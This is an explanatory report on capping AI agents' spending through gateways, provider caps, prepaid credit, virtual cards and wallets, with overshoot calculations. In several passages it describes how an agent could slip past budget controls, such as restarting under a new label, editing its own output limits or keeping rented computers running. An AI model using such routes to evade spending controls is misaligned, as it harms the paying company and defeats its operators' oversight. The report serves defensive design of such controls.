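A Cloudflare rule can set a separate budget for each value of a label, such as an agent's ID. The program that makes the call also writes the label, and when Cloudflare (2026) announced spend limits in June, it warned that its gateway "trusts whatever it receives". If the research agent spent $100 under one label and restarted under another, it would have another $100 to spend. This could happen by accident if its program generates a new ID at every start.

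To prevent this, the gateway has to take the label from a credential that the agent can't choose. Cloudflare added a way to do this in August, according to *Identity-aware controls are now available in AI Gateway* (2026). When someone signs in through Access, the company's login service, the gateway attaches a verified user ID to the request. It also removes any label from the caller that starts with Cloudflare's reserved prefix, so callers can't forge the ID.

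But programs that authenticate with a service token, a credential for software with no person present, don't get this ID. The June announcement had presented service tokens as a way to give each agent its own name and budget. With the documented features, a company could instead create a separate gateway for each unattended agent, with a rule that uses no labels and so counts all spending through that gateway together. Such a rule is also a useful backstop when other rules use labels, because Cloudflare blocks a request if any applicable rule is over budget.

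LiteLLM's tags have the same weakness when the caller sets them. According to LiteLLM's *Setting Tag Budgets*, a client that chooses its own tag can spend another service's budget. LiteLLM can reject tags that have no budget, which stops callers from inventing new tags but not from using another service's. Attaching the tag to the agent's key is safer, because every call with that key then counts towards the tag's budget. An agent can't get around a tag's budget by adding more tags to a request, because LiteLLM rejects the request if any of its tags is over budget.

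The Claude apps gateway ties spending to the developer who signed in, so renaming an agent does not change whose limit applies. However, the developer's agents and own work share one allowance, which a runaway agent can use up. Anthropic notes that the sign-in token identifies a person and cannot prove which program is using it. A token from someone in an administrator group can also be used to change spend limits, so an agent should never run under an administrator's sign-in.

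Redpanda tracks spending by the name under which the company registered the agent. Deleting an agent and creating it again under the same name doesn't reset its spending, and neither does replacing its individual budget, provided a default budget exists. But an agent with a new name gets a new allowance from the default budget, so anyone who can register agents can, in effect, create budgets.

### Ten calls in flight

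A gateway that checks only past spending can let through a call that exceeds the limit. Several calls running at the same time can also all pass the check, as the calls from Khan's three workers did.

Suppose ten sub-agents share the research agent's $100 budget and have spent $97.50. Each is about to make a call that will cost $1 but could cost up to $1.50. The result depends on how the gateway checks:

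- **Past spending, one call at a time.** The gateway admits calls at $97.50, $98.50 and $99.50, then stops. Total spending is $100.50.
- **Past spending, ten calls at once.** All ten calls see $97.50 and pass. Total spending is $107.50.
- **Reservations, ten calls at once.** One call reserves $1.50, which leaves $1, so the gateway refuses the other nine. When the first call settles, $1.50 is available again, enough for one retry. Total spending is $99.50.

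When a gateway checks only past spending, the possible overshoot is limited by the number of calls whose cost it hasn't recorded yet:

overshoot < unrecorded calls × the most one call can cost

For these ten calls, the bound is $15. A company can lower it by limiting how many calls run in parallel, which LiteLLM can do for each key. With a limit of two, the overshoot would stay below $3, as long as the gateway records each call's cost before admitting another. Cloudflare warns that its count can lag behind a burst of requests. Apache APISIX, another gateway, has a token quota with the same limitation because it does not reserve tokens for the answer.

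Streaming makes the problem worse because the answer arrives piece by piece, often over a minute or more, and the final token count normally comes at the end. An agent that starts one minute-long call per second has about 60 calls in flight at any time. By default, each running copy of Anthropic's gateway can have 256 requests open with the provider. At $1.09 each, the price of the research agent's 181st call, those requests would cost about $280.

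The agent's program may also disconnect before the final token count arrives. Anthropic's gateway then estimates the output tokens from the text it has already sent, at about four characters per token, so that cancelling early doesn't evade the cap. The estimate could still miss reasoning tokens that the provider charges for but doesn't send. PayPal's gateway is also designed to record usage after a disconnection.

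Batch jobs are harder to control because one request can contain thousands of prompts. LiteLLM receives only a reference to a file of prompts, so it can't price the job in advance and records the cost when the job finishes. Enforcing a strict budget requires either turning off batch jobs or adding a component that reads the file and reserves enough of the budget for the whole job.

### When the budget store fails

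Most gateways store budgets and spending in a separate database. If that database becomes unavailable, a gateway can either let calls through (failing open) or refuse them (failing closed). Failing open keeps agents working but leaves their spending unlimited until the database recovers.

If its database doesn't answer a spend check within two seconds, Anthropic's gateway lets the request through by default. Anthropic warns that checks can also time out while waiting for a database connection if the gateway has too few for its load. A burst of calls from a runaway agent could therefore help disable the check that should stop it, unless the company running the gateway has set it to fail closed.

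Failing open may not keep agents working either. When the database is down, each copy of Anthropic's gateway by default reports that it isn't ready, and many hosting systems then stop sending it traffic. A company can set a grace period to prevent this, and Anthropic gives 300 seconds as an example. Spending is unmetered during those five minutes, and at the rate of Mandiant's accounting agent it would exceed $4,000.

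LiteLLM keeps its current count of spending in Redis, a fast in-memory database, and a permanent record in a slower database. If Redis restarts from an old copy, the count can drop below the true spending. By default, LiteLLM catches the common cases by comparing the count with the last known spending total, but an agent may still exceed its limit for a while. In strict mode, LiteLLM checks the permanent record, though the copy it checks may be a few seconds old, and refuses a call if it can't verify spending from any source. Without a permanent database, LiteLLM does not enforce its overall budget and logs only one warning at startup.

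PayPal's gateway refuses requests when it can't evaluate an active budget. But PayPal first runs new budgets in shadow mode, where the gateway logs the calls it would have refused but still lets them through. Until someone switches a new budget to enforcement, it works only as an alert.

Failing closed is better for the research agent, because a battery survey can wait an hour. A company might reasonably choose to fail open for an agent that answers customers' phone calls, but then the agent's budget isn't a hard cap during an outage.

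### What happens after a refusal

Three of these gateways normally refuse an over-budget call with error code 429, and LiteLLM does so for some budgets. Web services also use this code for "too many requests", and many client programs respond to it by waiting and trying again. Redpanda formats the error like the provider's own rate-limit message so that existing software can handle it. Anthropic's gateway adds a do-not-retry marker and the number of seconds until the budget resets.

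Refused calls cost nothing at the provider, but an agent that keeps retrying will start spending again as soon as the budget resets, which under a daily cap happens at midnight. To stop the agent permanently, the company needs a lifetime budget or a block that a person must lift.

Some gateways can also send over-budget calls to a cheaper model. Cloudflare presents this as a way to avoid interrupting engineers' work. In LiteLLM's *Budget Fallbacks*, the agent gets an ordinary answer with no budget error. This is often sensible for a company that wants to reduce its bill, but spending continues after the limit is reached.

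In one of LiteLLM's examples, a key has a daily limit of $5 on its preferred model, then $2 on a second and $1 on a third, so the total limit is $8 a day. LiteLLM treats a fallback model without its own limit as unlimited. If the research agent switched after 180 calls to such a model at a tenth of the price, its next hundred calls would cost $14, and later calls would cost more as the conversation grew.

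LiteLLM also skips budget checks for any model with a configured price of zero. That makes sense for a model on the company's own computers, but a price of zero entered by mistake removes the limit. To keep fallbacks within the budget, the company can set a total limit for the key as well as limits for each model. In Cloudflare, a rule that counts all models together should do the same.

### One budget for a whole run

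Microsoft objects that a cap on one key doesn't limit the total spending of a run that uses several keys. This objection also applies to gateways more generally, because a gateway receives separate requests and normally can't link those that belong to the same task.

TokenOps tags every call with the ID of its run. A wrapper around the model client checks the run's total spending before each call and afterwards adds the call's cost to a ledger shared by all the run's agents. The wrapper can adjust the run, for example by switching models or shortening the prompt, or halt it. After a halt, the wrapper refuses all further calls until a person resumes the run. These decisions follow fixed rules because, as Microsoft argues, the model being controlled should not decide whether to stop itself.

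Microsoft tested this with a search tool that returned garbled results, so the research agent kept searching and could not finish. At about 80% of the budget, TokenOps switched to a cheaper model and prompted the agent to answer with what it had. Later, when the next call might have exceeded the remaining budget, TokenOps limited the length of the answer, and at the cap it halted the run.

In 27 other trials, the average cost of a run fell from $0.068 with no cost control to $0.014 with TokenOps, and the number of runs that finished within the cap rose from 18 to 26. These results are encouraging, but they are little evidence of an advantage over a gateway, because Microsoft didn't compare TokenOps with one. A run that finishes within the cap can also give a wrong answer, and moving to a cheaper model and stopping early might make the answer worse.

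TokenOps is also easier to get around than a gateway, since its wrapper runs in the agent's own program and has the same weaknesses as any counter there. The run ID needs protection too, because a new ID could come with a new budget. By default, the wrapper checks a local copy of the total and updates the shared ledger after each call, so parallel agents can still exceed the budget. A stricter setting checks the shared ledger before every call, which adds a short network delay.

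A company can get much of the benefit of a per-run limit from an ordinary gateway by creating a new key for each run, with a $100 lifetime budget. Every agent in the run uses that key, so the key's total spending is also the run's total. Microsoft acknowledges that LiteLLM can cap a multi-step run when all its calls use the same team's key. This method works only if a trusted program outside the run creates the keys.

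### Tools that spend money themselves

The research agent also pays one cent for each search. The gateway can count this toward the agent's budget only if it handles tool calls as well as model calls. Many agents connect to their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard, and a gateway can sit on that connection too.

LiteLLM's *MCP Cost Tracking* describes two ways to price a tool call. The company can set a fixed price for each tool or for all the tools on a server. In LiteLLM's example, most calls to one server cost $0.01, but sending an email costs $0.05. The company can also write code that calculates the price after each call. A fixed price is known in advance, so the gateway could reserve that amount before the call. If the price depends on the result, the gateway can reserve an amount only if the company also sets a maximum.

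Model and tool costs must also count towards the same balance. PayPal uses one platform for models and another for tools, and separate budgets in two such systems would double the limit, as on Microsoft's test bench. In *Bounded Autonomy*, model and tool calls pass through one gateway. But its ledger counts tokens, and a tool's output adds to the count when the agent includes it in a later model call. An expensive search that returns a short answer would probably add little to the count.

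A tool that itself spends money is harder to account for. If the research agent calls a service to summarize a long document, and that service makes twenty model calls of its own, the gateway receives only one request. LiteLLM's *Pass-Through Cost & Usage Tracking* reports that LiteLLM used to record zero tokens and zero cost when a service used several models to answer one request.

The service can now report its total cost at the start of its response, and LiteLLM adds that amount to the caller's spending without checking it. A service that reports too little could let the caller spend more than its budget allows. A service that streams its answer must send the cost report before the text, when it may not yet know the final cost. Even an accurate report arrives after the service has spent the money.

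It is safer for the service to make its own model calls through the same gateway, with a credential tied to the research agent's budget, so that the gateway can check each of the twenty calls before it happens. If an outside company runs the service, a fixed price per request is the best protection, because that company then pays any extra cost.

Some tool calls start charges that continue after the call ends. If the gateway counts only a fixed price for the call that starts the research agent's rented computer, it misses the hourly charge. The gateway could instead reserve $10 for five hours and refuse to start the computer unless it is set to shut down automatically after that time. The shutdown has to be outside the agent's control, because otherwise the agent could keep the computer running and spend more than $10.

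## Spending caps set at the model provider or cloud account

A model provider charges every call to an account, whichever program made it. A cap set at the provider therefore covers calls that a counter or gateway misses, such as calls from a test suite that found the company's key, or from the unattended pipelines that Anthropic tells companies to connect directly to the provider. It can also cover services that a gateway doesn't support. In the forum thread *Project limits not being respected*, an OpenAI customer wrote that they had not found a gateway that handled everything OpenAI offered, including its real-time interface and fine-tuning (further training of a model on the customer's own data).

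The provider also knows its own prices, so the company doesn't have to maintain a copy of the price list. The main weakness of provider caps is that they often take effect late.

### Why the refusal comes late

A provider runs one account's calls on many servers at once, and the cost of a call isn't final until the model has finished. The servers then send usage records to a central system, which prices them and adds them up. When the total passes the cap, the block has to reach every server. More calls get through while the system is totaling usage and while the block is spreading, so spending can exceed the cap. OpenAI attributes its delay to the time a block takes to spread, and Google attributes its delay to the reporting of usage and costs.

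A provider could avoid most of this overshoot by reserving each call's maximum cost before running it, as some gateways do. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google compare the spending recorded so far with the cap, and don't document a reservation step.

### The caps compared

Most of these caps apply to a whole organization or to a part of its account, which OpenAI and Google call a project and Anthropic calls a workspace. Customers can't attach them to a single agent or key, so to cap the research agent separately, the company has to give it its own project or workspace.

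OpenAI's *Spend limits* describes hard limits for organizations and projects. According to Anthropic's *Rate limits*, most customers are in one of three tiers, with monthly caps of $500, $1,000 and $200,000, and can set lower limits. Customers with custom terms have no monthly cap unless they set one.

Google has two overlapping controls. *Giving you more transparency and control over your Gemini API costs* (Stephen and Babar, 2026) announced monthly caps for projects that use Google's Gemini models. *Detect early and enforce firmly with Google Cloud's enhanced cost controls* (Nambi, 2026) announced a similar cap for four Google Cloud services. Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets* explains this second cap in detail. If a company sets both caps for the Gemini API, whichever receives cost data first blocks the project.

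AWS Budgets, a service from Amazon's cloud business, sends alerts and can trigger automatic actions. A company can use it to cut off model calls, but has to set up the cut-off itself.

| Cap | What it covers | Period | Reply to a blocked call | Stated delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI hard limit | An organization or one project | Month | Error 429 | "Not instantaneous" |
| Anthropic tier cap | An organization | Month | Error 429 | None stated |
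| Anthropic customer-set limit | An organization or one workspace | Month | Error 400 | None stated |
| Gemini project cap | One project's Gemini API use | Month | Not stated | About 10 minutes |
| Google Cloud spend cap | One service in one project | Month | Not stated | "Within minutes" for AI services |
| AWS Budgets with an automatic block | The costs that the budget tracks | Month, quarter, year or custom | Access denied | Updates 8–12 hours apart |

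Customers should expect to pay for any spending beyond the cap. Google says this explicitly for both of its caps, and AWS warns that costs can keep rising past the threshold before the customer gets a notice. OpenAI says only that recorded spending can slightly exceed the limit, and Anthropic doesn't address the question.

Like the gateways, OpenAI uses 429 for both spending limits and rate limits, so an agent's program has to read the more specific code in the response to tell them apart. OpenAI's *Troubleshooting API usage and spend limits* lists separate codes for a project's limit, an organization's limit, the ceiling that OpenAI assigns and an empty prepaid balance. Anthropic's tier cap also returns 429, but the response omits the usual waiting time, and retries fail until the next month or until Anthropic grants a higher cap. For limits that customers set themselves, Anthropic returns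 400, the code for an invalid request, so an agent might rewrite a request that had nothing wrong with it.

### OpenAI's hard limits disappeared and came back

When OpenAI introduced monthly project caps in May 2024, its settings page said that requests over the limit "will be rejected". Willison (2024), a developer who writes about AI, welcomed the feature because he could now publish a demo without risking bankruptcy if it became popular.

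OpenAI later turned these caps into alerts. The customer in *Project limits not being respected* tested a project with a $1 limit. OpenAI sent a warning email but kept answering calls, and its support staff confirmed that project limits now only triggered notifications. Customers in *Monthly Budget Limit Silently removed* complained that the organization-wide limit had changed in the same way without notice. In October 2025, ea016 wrote in *OpenAI removed budget limits from their API, you can only get warnings* that the change had happened a few months earlier. The only remaining limit was the one OpenAI assigned to each account, which went up to $200,000 a month.

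OpenAI restored hard limits on 22 July 2026, according to its *Changelog*. Before then, a company that had set a cap in 2024 and never checked it could have had only an alert for months, even though it hadn't changed any settings. Even now, a monthly limit doesn't block spending unless someone also turns on enforcement.

The $1 test is a cheap way to check whether a cap works. The company sets a very low limit on a spare project, spends past it and checks that the provider refuses further requests. The time between passing the limit and the first refusal gives a rough measure of the enforcement delay. The company can repeat the test every few months.

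### How far spending can run past a delayed cap

The overshoot depends on how fast the agent spends and how long the cap takes to act:

overshoot ≤ spending rate × enforcement delay + calls in flight × the most one call can cost

The last part matches the bound for a gateway that checks only past spending. Google confirms that it completes and charges for calls already in progress when a cap takes effect.

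An agent that spends $3 a minute under a cap with a ten-minute delay can spend $30 past the cap before the block takes effect. If it also has one call in flight that could cost $1.15, as the research agent does near the end of its budget, the overshoot could reach $31.15. A fleet of 100 such agents spends $300 a minute, so its overshoot could reach $3,000 plus $115 for the calls in flight.

| Delay | One agent | 100 agents |
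|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | $31.15 | $3,115 |
| 12 hours | $2,161.15 | $216,115 |

These amounts don't depend on the size of the cap, so a delay causes a proportionally larger overshoot on a small budget. An overshoot of $3,115 is 31% of a $10,000 budget but more than 31 times a $100 one. Google advises customers to set the cap slightly below the most they can afford. A cap of $68 would keep the single agent's total under $100. No cap would do the same for the fleet, because the agents could spend $3,115 before the first refusal even with a one-cent cap.

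The formula should use the highest rate the agent could reach during the delay. Starting more sub-agents in those ten minutes also increases the overshoot, so a delayed cap works much better with a rate limit.

The lowest of Anthropic's three published sets of rate limits lets an organization send most Claude models 2 million input tokens and receive 400,000 output tokens a minute. At the research agent's prices, using that full allowance would cost $12 a minute, or $120 over ten minutes. Under the highest set, ten minutes would cost $600.

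A company can set lower limits for a workspace. If they were 400,000 input tokens and 8,000 output tokens a minute, the research agent could spend up to $1.32 a minute, or $13.20 in ten minutes. The input limit can't be much lower, because the agent's 180th call alone contains 360,000 tokens.

For most models, Anthropic doesn't count repeated text read from a cache toward these token limits, although it charges a reduced price for it. Many models also have separate limits, so an agent that uses several at once can spend faster than any one limit would allow.

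Batch jobs can make the last part of the formula large. Even Anthropic's lowest limits allow 200,000 batch requests in the queue at a time. If each cost one cent, a full queue would add $2,000. Anthropic doesn't document whether reaching a spend cap stops requests already in the queue, so it is safer to assume they will run.

### Turning an AWS budget into a cap

AWS re:Post's *Governing Amazon Bedrock Costs*, a guide on AWS's community site, explains how to build a cut-off for Bedrock, the AWS service through which companies call AI models:

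1. The company gives each team its own labelled route to a model, so that the team's costs appear separately in the billing data.
2. It creates a budget that tracks costs with that label.
3. When actual spending reaches 100% of the budget, AWS Budgets sends a notification.
4. The notification starts a small program, which adds a rule to the team's permissions that forbids model calls.

The rule is reliable because on AWS an explicit prohibition overrides any permission the team already has. However, the cut-off happens after spending reaches the cap, because the notification has to wait for AWS's billing data. The guide includes this delay in its notes but elsewhere describes the cut-off as acting exactly at the cap.

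A new label doesn't appear in AWS Budgets until something with that label has cost money, so the company can't set a budget for a new agent until the agent has started spending. AWS also sends an alert for actual spending only once per budget period, so if someone restores the team's access in the middle of the month, the same alert won't start the program again.

An automatic action can also stop a rented computer, which would end the research agent's charge of $2 an hour. But many companies use Auto Scaling, an AWS feature that restarts or replaces computers when they stop, so the charge would continue. To prevent this, AWS recommends a second action that removes the permission to launch replacements.

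### Session limits and dollar limits on AWS

AWS also offers AgentCore, a set of tools for running agents. Some of its limits apply to a session or a single request, but AWS doesn't document any of them as a dollar cap on a session's model calls.

According to AWS's *Observability and cost controls*, an agent that runs in AgentCore's managed software stops by default after 75 cycles of reasoning and action, or after an hour. It has no token limit unless the company sets one. These limits apply to one invocation (one request to the agent), and the caller can override them. If each cycle makes one model call, the research agent's first invocation could cost about $18, and a second that continued the same conversation could cost about $51 under the same limit.

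AWS's *Control agent behaviors and cost beyond a single action* (2026) introduces policies that take account of what an agent has already done in a session. A policy can add up the agent's purchases and refuse the next one once the total reaches a budget. AgentCore's gateway checks the total before the purchase goes through. The total covers only one session, and AWS doesn't say that these policies count the cost of tokens in model calls.

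AWS also announced rate limits for the gateway at the same time. They restrict requests, tokens and open connections per second or per minute. According to AWS's *Add rate limits to a gateway*, the limits fail open by default if the rate-limit service is unavailable.

On 1 December 2026, AWS announced a dollar cap on model calls as part of Amazon Bedrock Gateway. Until then, AWS could show what each user spent on Bedrock but had no built-in way to enforce a per-user limit, according to AWS re:Post's *How to enforce per user spending limits on Amazon Bedrock*. In *AWS re:Invent*, Goldstuck quotes AWS chief executive Matt Garman as saying that each user, group or application gets a dollar budget "enforced before a request ever gets to the model".

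Goldstuck also reports that companies can see their spending within minutes. If the check uses the same figures, an agent spending $3 a minute could still overshoot the cap by several dollars.

Press accounts also differ on what happens when spending reaches the limit. Goldstuck writes that companies can set spending to stop automatically, while ITPro's *AWS eyes AI cost savings with new cost controls* (2026) describes administrators issuing a block. Valora Analitik's *AWS amplía su alianza con OpenAI y presenta el modelo Ergo* (2026) reports that the feature is still in a closed trial.

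### Spending that the caps leave out

Every Anthropic organization has a default workspace. Anthropic warns that a spend limit there might not count or stop some usage, including sessions in Claude Managed Agents (its service for hosting agents), use of its web console, and some use of Claude Code and its desktop app. A company could set a $100 limit on the default workspace, run the research agent as a managed agent, and find that the limit never stops it.

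The organization's own limit covers all this usage, but it also covers everyone else's work. Anthropic documents the gap only for the default workspace, so a separate workspace for the agent looks like the better remedy. The company should still test it with a small limit.

Google Cloud's caps are narrower. Each applies to one service in one project, and only four services are eligible: the Gemini API, Google's Agent Platform, and two services for running code, Cloud Run and Cloud Run functions. Google offers no spend cap that covers several services or projects, so a company that wants to limit an agent to $100 across the Gemini API and Cloud Run has to set two caps. If each is $100, the agent can spend $200. If the company splits the $100 evenly, the agent may reach its cap on one service with up to $50 unspent on the other.

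Google's list of services eligible for spending caps doesn't include ordinary rented computers. For eligible services, a cap blocks new usage but doesn't stop fixed charges for computing and storage already in place. Caps also don't cover subscriptions or customers who buy through a reseller.

Google's caps use cost estimates based on list prices, without discounts. A customer with a 20% discount would reach a $100 cap after spending $80, so the error stops spending early. For services where Google can't estimate costs quickly, the cap relies on ordinary billing data, which can take more than 24 hours to arrive.

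A Google Cloud cap can also stop applying. If someone lifts the cap after it has blocked a service, it won't block that service again until the next month unless they also raise the amount. If someone moves the project to a different billing account, Google deletes the cap and removes any block, so the company has to create the cap again.

### Monthly caps and lifetime budgets

Every cumulative dollar cap in the comparison except AWS Budgets resets monthly, so the overshoot can recur each month. For the agent that spends $3 a minute under a ten-minute delay, a $100 monthly cap could allow $1,573.80 in spending over a year instead of $1,200.

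Google Cloud's documentation says the block ends automatically at the start of the next month, when the recorded spending returns to zero. Nambi's announcement is less specific and describes the block as staying in place until someone lifts it.

A company can turn a monthly cap into something close to a lifetime budget by lowering the cap to the unspent amount before each reset. Suppose the research agent has spent $70 by the end of January. Shortly before the reset, an operator lowers the cap from $100 to $30. January's spending is above $30, so the provider blocks the agent for the rest of the month, and in February it can spend only the remaining $30. Once the total reaches $100, the operator revokes the agent's key. A script can make these changes, as long as the agent can't reach the script or its credentials. If the script fails to run before the January reset, the agent gets another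 $100.

AWS Budgets comes closer to a lifetime budget, because a company can choose a custom period of up to three years. The total doesn't reset each month, and the budget expires on its end date unless someone extends it. However, if an account leaves the company's group of AWS accounts, its budget stops counting what it spent before leaving, and AWS sends no notice. The longer period also doesn't make the cut-off faster.

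### Limits on single calls

A cumulative cap doesn't restrict the size of any one call, and a limit on one call's output doesn't restrict the number of calls. They complement each other because the size of a call affects how far spending can run past a delayed cap. If the company also limits calls per minute, it can calculate the overshoot from its own settings, without having to guess the agent's spending rate:

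overshoot ≤ (calls per minute × delay in minutes + calls in flight) × the most one call can cost

With three calls a minute, a ten-minute delay and one call in progress, 31 calls could get through. At up to $1.15 each, they would cost at most $35.65. If the agent's program also condensed the conversation to keep each call within 100,000 input tokens, each would cost at most $0.36, and all 31 at most $11.16.

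The output limit matters most when many calls run at once. If 100 calls are in flight when the block takes effect, a limit of 4,000 tokens per call caps their output cost at $6, while a limit of 128,000 would allow $192. A developer might see no reason to keep the limit low, because Anthropic says a higher one has no effect on its rate limits, which count only the tokens a model actually produces. The agent's program normally sets the output limit in each request, so if the agent can edit that program, a gateway has to set it instead.

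## Prepaid credit, virtual cards and wallets

The final point where a company can stop an agent's spending is the payment itself. The company can buy credit from a provider in advance, give the agent a virtual card (a card number with its own limit and no physical card), or let it pay from a digital wallet that follows fixed rules. Each limits how much money leaves the company. But many services bill after doing the work, so the company can owe more than the credit, card or wallet will cover.

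### A $50 card and a $400 bill

Suppose the company opens an account with a model provider that bills after use, and registers a virtual card with a $50 limit. Over the month, the research agent makes 363 calls, which cost about $400. The provider then charges the card, and the card's issuer declines. Issuers normally decline a charge above the limit instead of paying part of it, so the company still owes the full $400.

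The provider may have had no sign that the limit existed. A merchant can check a new card by requesting a zero-dollar authorization. Stripe, a payments company that issues virtual cards, approves these checks by default if they pass basic security tests, according to its *Issuing authorizations*.

Google's *Billing*, the guide to paying for its Gemini models, shows how this could happen. Under Postpay, its arrears plan, Google charges the customer at the end of the month or when costs reach a cap that depends on the account's payment history. The cap is $250 for the newest paying accounts and $2,000 for the next tier. Google's cap, not the card's limit, would stop a new account at about $250. An account in the next tier could reach $400 before Google tried the card. A declined payment can then suspend the account until the company resolves the problem, so the card can stop the agent, but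 only after the company owes the money.

The $50 limit is a payment limit, which caps what the card will pay out. It works as a liability limit, which caps what the company can owe, only if the service requires payment in advance. If the company had used the same card to buy $50 of credit on a prepaid account, the agent would have stopped after roughly $50 of use.

### Credit bought in advance

Prepayment works in three steps:

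1. Someone with billing rights buys credit, for example $100. This commits the money before the agent has used anything.
2. The provider meters each call and subtracts its cost from the balance.
3. When the recorded balance reaches zero, the provider refuses further calls.

The provider accepts each call without anyone approving it, as long as the recorded balance is positive and the account is within its other limits.

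New OpenAI accounts prepay for API usage, according to OpenAI's *Setting up and managing prepaid API billing*, and so do most organizations that use Claude, according to Anthropic's *How do I pay for my Claude API usage?*. Google is moving Gemini developers from Postpay to prepayment. Credit bought from any of the three companies lasts a year and doesn't reset each month, so it is closer to a lifetime budget than a monthly cap is. However, some Claude subscriptions add free API credit every month once a customer links them.

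Google keeps one prepaid balance for each billing account. When the balance reaches zero, every key in every linked project stops working, so a runaway agent can use up the credit that the other agents share. The research agent needs its own billing account to keep its $100 separate.

Buying credit doesn't always make an account prepaid. OpenAI sells credit to customers on monthly billing too, but it only reduces their next invoice, so buying $100 of credit doesn't limit spending to $100. Google's credit pays only for the Gemini API, while other Google Cloud services on the same account remain on Postpay. If the research agent rented its $2-an-hour computer from Google Cloud and left it running for 30 days, the company would owe $1,440 regardless of how much Gemini credit it had bought. If the company missed that payment, Google could also suspend its access to Gemini, and the remaining credit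 would be unusable until it paid.

### Automatic top-up

All three providers offer automatic top-ups when the balance runs low. With this feature on, spending no longer stops when the prepaid credit runs out. OpenAI turns it on by default when a customer sets up prepaid billing, and Google recommends it to avoid interruptions.

Google gives the example of adding $100 whenever the balance falls below $30. If the company starts with $100 under these settings, the first top-up comes after the research agent has spent $70, and the agent can keep spending until it reaches some other limit.

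OpenAI and Google let customers limit how much credit the system may buy automatically each month. With a monthly limit of $100, the agent could spend $200 in the first month (the original $100 credit and one $100 top-up) and $100 in each later month, or $1,300 over a year. OpenAI warns that this setting limits purchases, not usage, and manual purchases don't count towards it. Anthropic mentions no monthly limit on top-ups in its billing guide.

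For a fixed budget, the company should turn off automatic top-up. As a backstop, it can buy the credit with a virtual card whose lifetime limit caps the total paid in. If the card declines a top-up, OpenAI emails the company, and the agent can use only the remaining credit.

### Balances below zero

Even with automatic top-up off, a prepaid account can go into debt because providers measure usage late, as they do for spending caps. OpenAI tells customers not to "rely on the prepaid balance as an instantaneous spending cutoff." Google says it normally deducts costs within minutes, but an agent can keep spending until Google's block takes effect.

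Both companies record the excess as a negative balance and subtract it from the next purchase. A customer who is $30 below zero and buys $100 of credit gets $70 of service. If automatic top-up is on, the customer pays off the excess without anyone deciding to. Neither company's billing guide explains what happens to the debt of a customer who never buys credit again.

In the forum thread *Why can the Gemini API in batching go into a negative balance?*, a student reports a much larger debt. They added €10 of credit, ran a batch job and found a balance of about minus €70. A Gemini assistant had written the script and left the model's reasoning on, and Google's support said the job used about 17 million tokens. A reply that appears to come from Google says the system takes a few minutes to start blocking calls. This is one person's account, but it fits Google's own documentation, which warns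 that batch jobs and agent sessions may run past a project's spending cap.

An April 2026 report about OpenAI is harder to interpret. In *[CRITICAL BILLING BUG] $563.88 debt accrued on a $5 Prepaid Account*, a software engineer wrote that an automated agent had exhausted a $5 balance and that OpenAI then recorded $563.88 of further charges for more than 23 million tokens. The engineer's server logs reportedly showed OpenAI refusing calls during the same period. Possible explanations include that OpenAI accepted the calls before the block and recorded them late, or that it charged for calls it refused. The engineer quotes a support agent as saying that prepaid credit doesn't always stop usage immediately, which fits the first explanation. OpenAI didn't confirm the figures or the cause in the thread.

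A negative balance can also result from a billing error. On 1 July 2025, OpenAI deducted some charges twice, which pushed some accounts below zero and blocked their calls. It later corrected the balances.

These reports show that a company with a $5 balance can lose more than $5, though they can't show how often large debts occur. As with a delayed spending cap, buying less credit than the budget allows is safer because it leaves money to cover any overshoot. Batch jobs need a separate limit, since one job can cost more than the entire balance before the provider measures any of its usage.

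### How a virtual card approves a purchase

Stripe's cards for agents are documented in enough detail to follow a purchase from start to finish. The company first puts money into an account that funds its cards and creates a card with a spending limit. The purchase then goes like this:

1. The agent enters the card number at a merchant's checkout, and the merchant requests authorization through a card network such as Visa.
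2. Stripe checks that the funding account has enough money, that the card is active and that the purchase is within the card's limits.
3. If the company has set up its own approval program, Stripe sends it the details and waits two seconds for an answer. If none comes, Stripe follows a default that the company has chosen.
4. If the answer is yes, Stripe deducts the amount from the funding account and holds it.
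5. The merchant collects the money, usually a day or two later, and the hold becomes a final charge.

The issuer and the company's own program, if there is one, approve each payment, and the money is committed at step 4. The default in step 3 is another choice between failing open and failing closed, and for a strict budget it should be to decline.

A company can set per-purchase, periodic or lifetime limits. The lifetime limit is called "all_time" in HexDocs' *Stripe.Resources.Issuing.Card.SpendingControls.SpendingLimits*, the documentation of an independent software library for Stripe. If the company sets no limit, a default of $500 a day applies, which allows $15,000 in 30 days. According to Stripe's *Issuing spending controls*, a replacement card shares its limit with the card it replaces, so reporting a card lost doesn't create a new budget. A cardholder limit covers all of that cardholder's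 cards, which is useful when several agents each have a card.

Stripe describes its count of past spending as best-effort, and the count can lag by up to 30 seconds. Six sub-agents that each made a $30 purchase within that time might all be approved under a $100 limit, spending $180 in total. The balance of the funding account also limits spending, so keeping it low helps, though all the company's cards may draw on the same account.

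### When the final charge is larger

A card authorization resembles the reservation that a gateway makes before a model call, but the merchant can collect more than the issuer approved. Restaurants add tips, for example, and suppliers sometimes charge for a full order after shipping part of it. Stripe's *Issuing for agents* describes a merchant that has authorization for $75 and charges $92. Stripe warns that later tips and fees can take a card past its limit, and it never refuses to pay a charge that follows an approved authorization.

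The company can dispute the extra $17 through Stripe within 110 days after the charge clears, but it doesn't get the money back until it wins the dispute. A company that wants to keep spending within $100 therefore has to set the card's limit somewhat lower, or use the card only with merchants whose prices are fixed at checkout.

Some later charges do get a new check. If a hotel has authorization for $100 and then adds $20 for room service, it may send a second request, which the company can decline without affecting the first. Other charges can surprise a company that watches only its open holds:

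- Stripe releases a hold after a time if the merchant hasn't collected the money, but the merchant may still collect it later.
- Stripe allows recurring payments on an expired card, so an agent's subscription can continue after the card's expiry date. The company has to cancel the card to decline them.
- If Stripe's systems fail to answer in time, the card network can approve a purchase in Stripe's place for companies that have set up this fallback. Stripe then holds no money for it, but the merchant can still collect.

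### Wallets with a balance or an allowance

A digital wallet can limit an agent's spending regardless of the merchant's final charge, because the payer sends a fixed amount. An agent can't send more tokens than a cryptocurrency wallet holds, so a wallet with $100 of USDC, a token worth about one dollar, can pay out at most $100 unless somebody adds more.

Coinbase, a cryptocurrency company, also offers spend permissions, which let an agent spend from a larger wallet without controlling the whole balance. The wallet's owner signs a permission once, naming the spender, the token, the amount allowed per period, and the start and end dates. A smart contract, which is a program that runs on a blockchain (a shared public ledger), then approves each payment only if it fits within the remaining allowance. The money is committed when the transfer goes through.

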